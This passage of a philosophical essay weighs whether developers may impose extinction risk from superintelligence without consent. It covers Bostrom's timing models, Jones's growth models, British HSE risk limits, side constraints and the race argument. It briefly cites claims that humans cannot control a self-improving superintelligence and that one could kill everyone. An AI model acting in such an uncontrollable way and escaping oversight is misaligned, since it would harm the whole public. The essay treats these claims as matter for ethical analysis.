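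Trout would instead charge developers a fee each time they trained a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and experts, including the developers, would answer regular surveys about how likely each disaster was. To encourage honest answers, the surveys would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives the largest rewards for answers that turn out to be more common than the participants predicted. Developers have a motive to understate the danger, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting that company's fee.

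Trout's fee would depend on how dangerous the model was, unlike the fee that American nuclear operators used to pay for government cover, which was based on a reactor's maximum power, however safely the operator ran it. Trout's fee could also include the risk of extinction, which an insurer would leave out. At our low price for a life, the fee would be $4 billion for a one-in-a-million risk and $40 trillion for a 1% risk, so for a very dangerous model it would amount to a ban.

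Trout would spend the money on safety research instead of giving it to the farmer. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the research might make him safer, and he may well care more about that than about 50 cents. But it doesn't address how the profits would be shared if the project succeeds. *Risk, Precaution, Responsibility, and Equal Concern* concludes that when harm is irreversible, fairness has to be secured in advance, and that risks that are hard to study call for extra precautions. For superintelligence, that would mean making it safer and settling who gets the profits before anyone builds it.

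### Equal chances and shared disasters

If fairness only meant spreading danger equally, it would sometimes favour catastrophes. Ralph Keeney proved a version of this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), which prompted the experiment on catastrophe aversion described earlier.

Suppose Ann has a chance *p* of dying and Bob has a smaller chance *q*, and the two risks are independent. The chance that both die is *pq*. Now move an amount *d* of the risk from Ann to Bob, without making Bob's risk larger than hers. The expected number of deaths is still *p* + *q*, but the chance that both die becomes

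(*p* − *d*)(*q* + *d*) = *pq* + *d*(*p* − *q* − *d*).

The last term is positive, because *d* can't be more than half the gap between *p* and *q*. So making independent risks more equal always raises the chance that both people die, and raises the chance that neither dies by the same amount. Someone who always prefers the more equal risks, and otherwise cares only about the number of deaths, must therefore prefer two independent one-half chances of death to one certain death.

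In *Catastrophic Risk*, H. Orri Stefánsson imagines that Ann and Bob are the only two doctors in a remote village. The village would struggle to attract new doctors, so losing both would be a catastrophe. He considers the first two policies below and two others in which a single coin toss decides what happens to both doctors. The expected number of deaths is one under each policy.

| Policy | Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Chance that both die | Chance that exactly one dies |
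|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Each doctor has a separate coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| One coin decides which doctor dies | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| One coin decides whether both die or neither does | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

If one coin decides which doctor dies, Ann and Bob have equal chances and the village always keeps a doctor. This doesn't contradict Keeney, because the two risks are no longer independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, show that making linked risks more equal can raise or lower the chance of a catastrophe. In their example, a better navigation system for cars might make accident risks more equal by helping the worst drivers most, but a software bug could crash every car on the same day.

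*Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (Keeney and Winkler, 1985) distinguishes equality of outcome from equality of chances. If a coin toss decides which of the two doctors dies, they have equal chances but end up as unequal as possible. If one toss decides whether both live or both die, their outcomes are always equal. Someone who wants equal outcomes therefore has a reason to choose one toss for both, even though that policy is the most likely to leave the village with no doctor.

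Extinction from AI would be like the last policy, but with eight billion people. A 1% chance of extinction has the same expected number of deaths as a disaster that is certain to kill 80 million people, mostly in poor countries, but extinction is more equal in both senses. It is hard to see why that should count in its favour, since nobody who dies is better off because everyone else died too.

Suppose a developer could build a shelter that would keep its staff alive if its superintelligence killed everyone else. People would then share the risk less equally, but the shelter might save the human species. Most of us would still resent it, and we would be partly justified, because developers who expected to survive might take less care with everyone else's lives.

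### What unfairness adds

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is only one in a million and well-informed people everywhere, including the farmer, have voted for superintelligence, but the developers will keep nearly all the profits. The farmer voted yes because his child is ill and he has no other hope of a cure. He can still complain that the terms are unfair, much as the dying woman in the drug trial could, because he had little choice but to accept them.

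His complaint would be a reason to change the terms rather than to stop the project. The developers could answer it by sharing the profits and paying for the precautions themselves. Unfairness makes a dangerous project worse, but it is seldom the best reason to forbid one. At a 10% risk, for example, these measures wouldn't be nearly enough, but the main objection would be the danger.

An unfair split of risks and benefits gives people a complaint even if superintelligence goes well. A farmer could then say that the developers had risked his life and kept the benefits for themselves. They could still pay him at that point, but they might no longer have any reason to, so he would be wise to ask for a binding promise of payment before they start.

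## Do expected-value analyses of AI risk leave consent and fairness out?

Even a developer who had promised everyone a fair share of the profits would have to show that superintelligence was worth the danger. The usual way is to calculate its expected value. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does this in unusual detail and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is "often worth accepting". The paper shocked Häggström because Bostrom had long been a leading advocate of reducing the risk of human extinction.

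Bostrom argues from a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He has said he wouldn't endorse this view on its own, but thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more complicated truth.

### Now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence today with never launching one. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it succeeds, he expects medicine to stop ageing and to hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

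(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that *x* must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

We used the same inequality to ask whether a longer life could compensate one person for the risk, but here it uses averages for the whole world. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. Bostrom also lets the quality of life change. If each of those 60 years were twice as good as a year is now, they would count as 120, and the limit would rise to two thirds.

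Even when people gain on average, they can differ widely in how much risk is worth taking. Suppose success would add 20 years to everybody's life. A girl with 75 years left would gain life expectancy only if the risk were below 21%, while a man with eight years left would gain at any risk up to 71%. At a risk of 30%, the average person gains slightly but the girl loses.

### When to launch

In Bostrom's later models, people can wait while researchers make the technology safer, although some will die of other causes in the meantime. He assumes that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. It follows from his formula for the best launch date that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

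(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, *r* is about 0.051 and the best time to launch is in about nine years, when the risk is 32%. Waiting another year would then give each person about a 2.5% chance of dying first, which would cancel the benefit of a safer launch.

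By that date, about a fifth of the people alive today would have died of other causes, and the launch would have nearly a one-in-three chance of killing the rest. Even so, this plan gives people a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 if the launch happened immediately. The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should accept at launch. If the risk started at 80%, they would wait 18 years and still launch when it fell to 32%.

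If research instead cut the risk by 20% a year, they should wait until it falls to about 10%. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly pointless. If the risk is extremely high and research doesn't reduce it at all, they should never launch.

Bostrom also counts each extra year of life as worth less than the one before, since few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. This lengthens the best delay somewhat. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens it too, but can shorten it if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now.

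Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, he expects researchers to learn a great deal in the first weeks or months of studying it, make good progress for about a year, and then slow down. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many scenarios he would speed up the work before that stage, and he often recommends a pause of a few months or years once developers reach it.

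In one version of this model, nobody knows at first whether the system's risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. These tests can identify a very risky system fairly well but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing.

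In all these models, a single decision-maker with one attitude to risk chooses for everyone. Bostrom compares this to turning a knob, and acknowledges that nobody really controls the timing. The models include how long people live, how good their lives are and how impatient they are, but not whether anyone has agreed to the launch.

### Who should want it sooner?

Bostrom pays more attention to fairness than to consent. He points out that the best launch date differs from person to person, because the old and the sick can't wait long, and people whose lives are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, should therefore favour an earlier launch than his other calculations suggest.

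Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average, even though their populations are younger, because their life expectancy is shorter.

Bostrom also considers the view that a person who has lived about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. This would favour a much later launch, because the young would have the most to lose. He rejects the view, arguing that people hold it mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which a superintelligence might cure. Even now, old people value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

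Fairness doesn't always count against taking the risk. If life-extending treatments would reach everyone, a healthy 30-year-old professional who wants to wait until superintelligence is safe is asking older and poorer people to give up their only chance of a much longer life.

But Bostrom's argument depends on the treatments reaching everyone. He says that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might gain "disproportionate profits and glory", but he leaves these questions outside the paper, although complaints of unfairness are usually about them. If the farmer in Chad could never afford the treatment, giving extra weight to his interests would be a reason to delay the launch.

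Even if the gamble is good for an old person, he might not choose it. Bostrom notes in a footnote that an old person may want a later launch for the sake of a grandchild. He suspects that such concerns roughly cancel out, because young people also care about their parents. That is plausible when we add up everybody's interests, but it gives us no reason to override a grandmother who would rather die at 85 than put her grandson at risk.

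### Growth and the far future

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk people should accept for higher incomes. In his model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. He estimates that a year of life is worth about six times an average American's yearly consumption ($250,000 against roughly $40,000). As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to further growth. In the model, they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption, because the expected loss from a 1% risk of death then equals the gain from 10% growth.

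How long they should run the AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If their wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, they should run it for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times higher but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%. If the AI is twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, they should never use it under either assumption.

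In Jones's second model, people take a single risk of extinction at the start, and longer lives justify far more risk than money does. If the value of extra money declines at the faster rate, the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth is 4.9%. It rises to 29% if AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without longer lives, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only about 7%.

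Jones expects poor people to accept more risk than rich ones, because extra income would benefit them more. He also worries about whose preferences will count. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes him as saying that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. This worry is close to a complaint about consent, which his model doesn't account for. Jones could use a more cautious person's preferences instead, but nobody would have asked that person whether they accept the risk.

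Calculations that include future generations can support either delaying superintelligence or building it sooner. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 estimate that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This implies that extinction would mean the loss of at least 10¹⁶ lives, so a cut of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 trillion lives. About 62 million people die each year. Even if each year of delay led to that many deaths, the estimate would justify waiting more than a million years to make superintelligence one percentage point safer.

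Yet Jones finds that caring about the future can also justify very large risks. If AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk approaches zero as he gives the future more weight. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would benefit from longer lives.

Anyone relying on these calculations would first have to decide whose lives count and how much AI could extend them. But answering those questions would not bring consent into the calculation. If only expected value mattered morally, Bostrom's 2013 estimate would justify killing a million people against their will to reduce existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom didn't recommend this, but ruling it out requires a moral principle that isn't in the calculation.

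### Surgery and Russian roulette

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that humans can't control a machine that keeps making itself smarter. They compare building one to playing Russian roulette with humanity when there is "a live round in almost every chamber". Bostrom objects that refusing to build superintelligence, unlike refusing to play roulette, doesn't keep people safe, because they will still die of something else. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who can expect to live for several months without a bypass operation. The operation might kill her at once, but it could also give her many more years. She might do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

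The average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years left to live, not a few months. Someone in that position could reasonably refuse an operation with a 32% death rate, even if success meant living for centuries.

More importantly, a surgeon needs the patient's consent. When Bostrom posted his paper online, a commenter objected that it left out the patient's preferences and let a social planner decide when to operate. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but an analysis of the trade-offs can help her make it. He thinks we can likewise study the consequences of launching a superintelligence without settling who ought to decide. He added that the real decision probably won't come from a very legitimate process anyway, so the practical question may be how different people should try to influence it.

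This is a good defence of doing the calculation, since a patient can't give informed consent without knowing the odds. But showing that an operation would raise a patient's life expectancy doesn't establish that the surgeon may perform it. Building a superintelligence would also be like operating on eight billion people at once, some of them dying and some of them healthy children. Hunt and Yampolskiy's gun comparison leaves out the benefits, but it does capture that a few people would be imposing the risk on everybody else.

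Häggström mainly objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Bostrom says he is considering only existing people, which Häggström calls a "deniability clause" because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as merely the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks philosophers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the head of an AI company might read it and feel encouraged.

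Bostrom says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis "does not on its own imply" any particular policy. In a note to the online version, he repeats the warning, advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and says that finding the best date overall would require weighing other important considerations. So it is unfair to say that he recommends accepting a 97% risk. But he also writes that surgery is the appropriate analogy and offers his slogan as a practical upshot. A hurried reader could easily take these remarks as advice that, by his own account, the analysis can't support.

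### Killing 97% of people for certain

Another commenter noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, the same as with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives that long. So if launching is worthwhile under the model when it has a 97% chance of killing everyone, it is also worthwhile when it is certain to kill 97% of people.

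The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the massacre abhorrent. They also thought the gamble was worse if we care even slightly about future generations, because the massacre would leave survivors who could have children. The problem also arises below 97%. In the timing example above, the best launch has a 32% chance of killing everyone, and it gets the same score in the model as a launch that is certain to kill 32% of the people still alive.

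Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. He adds that many people would not consider the two equivalent, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risk.

Bostrom replied to the commenter that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not when it would be acceptable. He added that a lottery to choose the victims would give people equal chances but very unequal lives, which some egalitarians would object to. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the consequences were the same by every measure.

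His point about unequal lives explains why someone might prefer the gamble, though it is odd to think that killing the last 3% would improve matters by making everyone equal. His last answer concedes that how people come to die can matter, not only how many die, as defenders of consent have been saying. It also doesn't help developers much, because they would be building the machine and switching it on, not just letting technology progress.

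The commenter's argument leaves out part of what makes the massacre horrible, which is that 3% of people would live for centuries at the expense of everyone else. Nobody would do that in the gamble, so we can't assume that the gamble is just as bad. But Bostrom's model also leaves out this difference.

### Giving imposed deaths more weight

The simplest way to include consent is to count a death as worse if someone imposed the risk of it. Suppose each year of life that an imposed catastrophe destroys counts *w* times as much as a year that success adds. Success adds 1,360 years to the average life (1,400 − 40), and failure takes away 40. Launching is then worthwhile only if

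1,360 × (1 − *x*) > 40 × *w* × *x*,

so the highest acceptable risk is

1,360 / (1,360 + 40*w*).

This formula is only an illustration, and neither Bostrom nor Jones uses it. The table also gives the results if success would leave people with 60 years instead of 1,400, in which case 20 replaces 1,360 in the formula.

| Weight on imposed deaths (*w*) | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 60 years |
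|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33% |
| 10 | 77% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 0.05% |

Giving involuntary risk extra weight can make a large difference, but nobody knows what the weight should be. Even a reliable version of Starr's factor of a thousand would not settle this, because it would measure what people tolerate rather than what they are owed.

Officials do use something like a weight. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing a death at about £1 million when comparing the costs and benefits of a safety measure. It considered higher values appropriate for risks that people seem especially averse to.

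This approach has the advantage of treating consent as a matter of degree. If some people had freely agreed to the risk, we could give their deaths a weight of 1 and everyone else's a higher weight. The approach also fits the common belief that an imposed risk needs a stronger justification than a voluntary one, though not an infinitely strong one.

However, a large enough benefit can outweigh any fixed weight. Bostrom mentions that people might one day copy their minds into computers and keep backups, which could extend their lives far beyond 1,400 years. If success gave people 1.4 million years, the highest acceptable risk at a weight of 1,000 would be 97% again. A developer could then answer every objection by promising a longer life. By contrast, a surgeon can't override a patient's refusal by finding that the operation would add 50 years to the patient's life instead of five.

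A weight also doesn't settle who should decide. Someone at an AI company could choose the value of *w*, run the calculation and go ahead without asking anyone. And the weight doesn't distinguish the gamble from the massacre, since both involve the same expected number of imposed deaths.

### Official risk limits

Regulators also set limits on risk that don't depend on the benefits. HSE describes an equity-based approach, which starts from the idea that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. If an activity exposes anyone to more risk than the limit and can't be made safer, it is unacceptable "whatever the benefits". HSE contrasts this with a utility-based approach, which compares costs and benefits but sets no upper limit on risk.

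HSE uses both. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as generally unacceptable for workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 when someone imposes a risk on the public "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers a risk below about 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between these levels, people may tolerate a risk for its benefits, provided that those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. Above the upper limit, those responsible must reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost", according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*.

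The limits for workers and for the public differ by a factor of ten, roughly because workers have more choice and are paid. If we used that factor as a weight in Bostrom's model, the highest acceptable risk would still be 77%. A separate limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would rule out any risk close to that. Whether benefits can outweigh the objection to imposed risks therefore matters more than how strong the objection is.

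These limits also have some public authority. They go back to the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He thought public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk, and wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to. This falls well short of a vote, but AI companies have nothing comparable. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI governance lacks a socially accepted risk tolerance like those regulators developed for nuclear energy.

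*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours, while AI companies usually set capability thresholds at which they take extra precautions. A model's capabilities are easier to test than the chance of a catastrophe, but the public can't tell from these thresholds how much risk they face. Many companies also estimate only the risk a model adds to a baseline they have chosen, which may look small if the baseline is already dangerous.

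Saeri and colleagues say that many official frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require precautions. Their expert panel estimated at least that chance for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and more than 10% for five of them even with cost-effective precautions. But the panel counted some purely financial losses as catastrophes, and the researchers chose 10% as a convenient reference point, not as a limit on tolerable risk.

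We can't apply the British limits to these estimates without knowing how many people would die. A 10% chance over five years is about 2.1% a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be 210 times the limit for the public. If it killed a million people chosen at random worldwide, each person's yearly risk would be less than three in a million, well within the limit. A limit on individual risk can therefore allow a very large disaster, as we saw with the river and the toxic chemical. Even for extinction, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would permit 800,000 expected deaths a year and a 1% chance of extinction over a century.

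Under HSE's separate rule for accidents that kill many people at once, a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on a cluster of plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, whose risks ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements. Tightening the limit in proportion to the number of deaths would make the highest tolerable chance of extinction about one in 800 billion a year. This comparison is rough, because HSE warns that the rule may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam. Kent's limit for global catastrophe, which he derived from radiation policy, is about a thousand times stricter.

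Separate limits on risk protect people whose interests would be sacrificed if only total benefit counted. But the numbers are partly arbitrary, and HSE calls them guidelines to interpret with common sense. It says they "rarely bite", because most industries are much safer than the limits require and public concern often decides the matter first. It also allows an activity to exceed them for exceptional reasons, which the developers of a superintelligence would surely claim to have. Meeting a limit doesn't show that anyone has agreed to the remaining risk, or that the profits are fairly shared. And because nobody has accident statistics for superintelligence, a developer can meet a limit on paper by estimating the risk optimistically.

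### Side constraints

Someone who thinks that consent is a right might reject both weights and numerical limits, and treat consent as a side constraint. A side constraint is a moral limit on how we may pursue good results, rather than one more item to weigh against them. Most people believe in at least one, for example, that a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor even if his organs would save five dying patients. If there is a similar constraint against gambling with people's lives without their permission, then neither Bostrom's 1,400 years nor 1.4 million years could justify the launch.

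Governments have adopted rules of this kind for some weapons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat certain risks as categorically intolerable, and that campaigners now want similar "red lines" for AI. HSE similarly says that society rejects some hazards because "the consequences are too extreme, however small the likelihood".

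A red line forbids a dangerous act even if the public wants it, whereas a requirement of consent forbids the act only until people have agreed to it. A requirement of consent could therefore permit a 5% risk that voters had approved and forbid a 1% risk that a company took by itself. It also explains the surgeon's position better than a weight or a limit can, because she lacks the patient's permission, and making the operation safer or more beneficial doesn't supply it.

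But a side constraint doesn't account well for the size of a risk. If it covers every risk, it forbids everyday activities such as making toast, so it needs a threshold, and choosing one raises all the problems discussed earlier. It also forbids a 1% risk and a 90% risk equally, although a developer who was going to ignore the constraint would do far less wrong by taking the smaller one. And it can be too rigid. Suppose a disease was about to kill half of humanity, and only a superintelligence with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster could stop it in time. Few people would insist on a referendum first. If the constraint gives way in an emergency, it depends partly on the benefits, and we have to decide how large they must be.

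A constraint about consent also wouldn't settle how to share the profits, since desperate people may agree to unfair terms.

These approaches work better together. Except in emergencies, developers might need public authorisation before taking more than a very low risk of extinction. The public could also set an upper limit on the risk and make approval conditional on a binding agreement about the profits. Expected-value models would still be useful for showing voters the likely harm from each choice.

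For example, suppose voters were considering a 5% limit on the risk of extinction, and the risk began at 50% and fell by 5% a year. In Bostrom's timing model, they would have to wait about 45 years for the launch instead of nine. Their life expectancy would be 460 years instead of 774, and two thirds of the people now alive would die of other causes before the launch. Some voters would think this too much to give up, while others would gladly accept it to avoid a 32% chance of extinction. Their disagreement would not be due to a miscalculation by either group.

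## Do deaths without advanced AI, or a rival who would build it anyway, justify the risk?

About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom points out, and a successful superintelligence might save many of them. Some of the people who would die during a 45-year wait for it would never agree to that wait. Anyone who says that developers need consent to launch a superintelligence should therefore explain why delaying it doesn't require consent too. Developers can also argue that someone less careful will build superintelligence if they don't.

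The deaths are personal for Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Amodei himself survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

### The price of waiting

About 62 million people die each year (170,000 a day), or 0.78% of the world's population. Suppose a superintelligence would prevent all these deaths from the day of its launch. Each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, so if we count only deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than 0.78 percentage points. Launching at a 10% risk would cause as many expected deaths as waiting 13 years.

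The harm from waiting is probably smaller, because cures take time. Bostrom expects medicines from AI slightly weaker than superintelligence to need long clinical trials, and more time to reach people around the world. He also says that if weaker or more specialised AI produced a treatment for ageing, waiting much longer could make sense. In his example, if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a safer launch would expose people to less danger than waiting ten years does now.

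But a year's delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to lower the risk. Otherwise, people will have lost their chance of a cure for nothing.

### Causing and allowing harm

The British philosopher Philippa Foot described rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. If one other person needs help somewhere else, they may leave him and save the five. But if a man lies trapped on the narrow road ahead, they may not drive over him, even though one person dies and five live in both cases. Most of us agree with both judgments. The rescuers allow a death in the first case and cause one in the second.

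This distinction helps explain why a launch needs consent and a decision not to launch doesn't. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate on her, but not to decline to operate. If people needed permission not to help, a biologist would have to ask every cancer patient before choosing to study beetles instead of cancer.

The philosopher James Rachels denied that killing is in itself worse than letting die. He imagined a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another who comes in with the same plan, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. The second man seems just as bad as the first. But he wants the boy dead and could save him at no risk to anyone. A developer who holds back a superintelligence needn't want anybody to die, and can't use it to help an old man with heart disease without endangering everyone else.

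We can also accept the distinction between causing and allowing deaths but doubt that it matters enough to outweigh so many deaths. Häggström's hypothetical model, with its one-in-a-million chance of extinction, carries 8,000 expected deaths. Even if causing a death were a thousand times worse than allowing one, this would be only as bad as allowing 8 million deaths, fewer than now occur in seven weeks. If a superintelligence were that safe, and nothing else could produce the cures, a long delay would be hard to defend. At a 10% risk, a much smaller weight could support a long delay. If causing a death were only ten times worse than allowing one, the launch would be as bad as allowing 129 years of deaths at the present rate.

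### Stopping a rescue

A company that decides not to build superintelligence at most allows some deaths. A government that bans it goes further, because it stops other people from attempting a rescue. If a man on a pier holds back a swimmer who is about to save a drowning child, he does more than allow the child to die. The philosopher Matthew Hanser treats preventing a rescue as distinct from both killing and letting die. In the swimmer case, at least, it seems much closer to killing.

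However, it isn't always wrong to stop a rescue. A passer-by may take the keys from Foot's rescuers to keep them from driving over the trapped man, even though the five will drown, because the five had no right to be saved in that way. The same seems true if the road runs through a village and driving fast enough to reach the five has a 10% chance of killing everyone who lives there. If the chance were one in a million, he would need to justify taking the keys.

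A ban on superintelligence may well prevent people from being saved and still be justified, depending on how dangerous superintelligence is and whether there is a safer way to save them. A ban that also covered AI tools for designing drugs would be much harder to defend, since those tools could save lives without putting everyone else in danger.

### What a dying person can agree to

Suppose a man with three months to live would gladly accept a 10% chance of dying today for a chance of a cure. We would normally let him try a drug with that risk. But if the drug had a 10% chance of starting a fatal epidemic, his consent alone wouldn't justify giving it to him, because he can't accept that danger on behalf of his neighbours.

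Finding more volunteers doesn't help. If 60 million dying people agreed to the launch of a superintelligence, they would have accepted the risk only for themselves, and more than 7.9 billion others would still be exposed to it. The volunteers' consent might be enough if developers could seal the system on an island where only the volunteers could die, but nobody knows how to do this with a superintelligence.

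The gamble is also much worse for the young. A 10% risk shortens the dying man's life expectancy by nine days, and a five-year-old girl's by about seven years.

The dying man's need matters. He can fairly ask others to accept a small risk for his sake, such as the risk from an ambulance that runs red lights, and he should have a vote on superintelligence like everyone else. But his willingness to take the risk first doesn't settle the matter, because everyone else would be exposed to it at the same time.

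### Joining the race to make it safer

If someone is going to endanger the girl anyway, a careful developer could claim to be protecting her. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian governments would keep going. He couldn't see how anyone would persuade those governments to stop.

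Some invented numbers make the argument clearer. Suppose careless companies are going to build a superintelligence with a 20% chance of causing extinction. A careful developer could join them. It would have an even chance of finishing first, and its system would carry a risk of only 10%. If whoever finishes first decides everyone's fate, the total risk falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

If the careful developer joins, expected deaths fall by 400 million. The farmer in Chad is in danger either way, but he is safer if the developer joins. Even Steigleder, who forbids most large risks, allows a practice that prevents a greater danger when nothing safer could. If the numbers are right, reducing an existing danger is a much better defence of joining than the promise of new medicines.

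The careful developer would itself cause five of the 15 percentage points of risk, since it has a 50% chance of finishing first and a 10% chance of causing extinction if it does. If it stayed out, it would cause none of the risk but allow all 20 points. So if causing extinction is more than twice as bad as failing to prevent it, the developer should stay out. This seems to give too much weight to whether the developer itself causes the harm. Foot's trapped man gains nothing when the rescuers drive over him to reach the five, but the farmer's own chance of dying falls if the developer takes part. In this respect the developer is more like a surgeon, though a surgeon would ask the farmer first, and the farmer would have good reason to agree if the developer's numbers are right.

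### Does joining speed up the race?

This calculation assumes that the careless companies behave the same way whether or not the careful developer joins them. If they hurry to keep ahead, everyone has less time to make their systems safe. Suppose this raises both risks by 40%, to 14% for the careful developer and 28% for the others. The overall risk is then 21%, which is worse than the 20% if the developer had stayed out. Joining increases the overall risk whenever it raises both risks by more than a third.

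A careful developer might also make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done this, other companies become much more interested in the practice. If such pressure cut the careless companies' risk from 20% to 16% and nobody hurried, the total risk would be 13%.

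Amodei believes Anthropic has reduced the overall risk, but he acknowledges that a leading company has more influence on others and "accelerates the field". Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so we can't tell which effect is larger. In September he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, including at Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) says he thinks Anthropic is winning the race. Given this evidence, a developer can't simply assume that its rivals' risk has risen by less than a third.

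The sum also leaves out the developer's other options. Suppose that staying out and campaigning for regulation would create a 40% chance of an agreement that cut the risk to 5%. The total risk would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%, slightly lower than if the developer joined. These figures are no more reliable than the others, but they show that being better than whoever would replace it isn't enough to justify joining. Joining must also be better than the other ways the developer could use its talent and money.

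### The chemist and the captives

A hired killer can't excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. Even if refusing would have saved nobody, he still killed the victim. A careful AI developer has a stronger case, because it claims that its involvement makes things better.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams discussed someone in a similar position. George, an unemployed chemist, can have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue it with more zeal. A utilitarian would tell him to take it. Williams thought this advice was wrong because George would have to treat his deepest commitments as one more thing to trade away.

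George's refusal might be self-indulgent if taking the job would save many lives. But he would do good by working slowly, whereas an AI developer has to stay near the front of the race to have much influence.

In another of Williams's cases, a captain is about to shoot twenty captives but offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visitor, shoots one. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept. The case seems to give some support to a developer who takes a smaller risk to prevent a larger one, but the captives are begging Jim to accept, whereas nobody has asked the farmer whether he accepts the developer's risk.

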